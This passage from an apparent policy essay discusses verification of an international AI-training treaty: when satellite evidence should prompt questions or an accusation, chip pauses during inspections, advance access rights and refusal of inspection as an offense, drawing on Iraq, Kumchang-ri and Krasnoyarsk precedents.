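Size is the main feature visible from above that also limits training. States could agree to run inference only in small, separate buildings, but buildings too small for a run of 10^26 operations would also be small enough for satellites to miss. Fast cables could also let several sites work as a single, larger data center. No external feature seems to show what a data center can do in the way that the features SALT II required showed what a bomber could do.

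### When to accuse

According to the Iraq Inquiry, Blix told the British prime minister, Tony Blair, in February 2003 that he tended to think Iraq was still hiding weapons but that he needed evidence. Blair replied that the intelligence was clear. Iraq was not hiding weapons, and only Blix's approach of seeking evidence left room to find that out.

That is the main argument for waiting for an inspection. The Kumchang-ri case supports it too, because if the United States had acted on the satellite images alone, it would have punished North Korea for empty tunnels.

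The argument for acting sooner is that inspections can take longer than the violation. The first visit to Kumchang-ri came about ten months after the 1998 images, and the Soviet Union took six years to admit that its Krasnoyarsk radar was a violation. By comparison, Huawei's operating buildings at Horinger could perform 10^26 operations in 18 days. Prohibited training is also harder to undo than building a radar, which can be torn down, because a developer can copy the finished model.

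As an option between waiting and accusing, Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could, in extreme cases, demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI chips while they investigate. This would stop any violation at the declared sites, but not at a secret one. If servers and networking cost $26 billion per gigawatt and last five years, a two-week pause at a 100 MW site would waste about $20 million in equipment time, a small loss compared with the collapse of a treaty. Pausing every site in a country would cost far more and could interrupt services that people depend on. A rival might also demand pauses just to slow a competitor, so the agreement would have to limit how often anyone could ask.

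Another suggestion is to impose partial penalties for ambiguous findings, so that a state can't profit from a series of them. This seems unwise when the evidence is as weak as a rhythm in power use, because a state whose compliant supercomputer set off the detector every week would be penalized each time.

The parties can avoid much of the delay by agreeing on access in advance. The United States had to bargain for months over Kumchang-ri because it had no right to enter. In Iraq, the inspectors could go anywhere, and Blix's teams were never refused access. An AI agreement could give a state a few days to provide an explanation and a week to allow a visit, and require a pause at that one site if the state missed these deadlines.

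The agreement could also make refusing an agreed inspection a violation in itself. Iraq often refused UNSCOM inspectors access in the 1990s, and outsiders took the refusals as proof that it was hiding something. Hans Blix thought some of them came from humiliation and frustration. If refusal is a separate offense, the other parties can respond to it without claiming to know what is in the building.

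A clear image may justify an accusation when a rule bans the building, as with the radar at Krasnoyarsk. When the rule limits a training run, outside evidence can justify urgent questions, a quick visit and perhaps a short pause, but an accusation should wait until someone has checked what the chips were doing.
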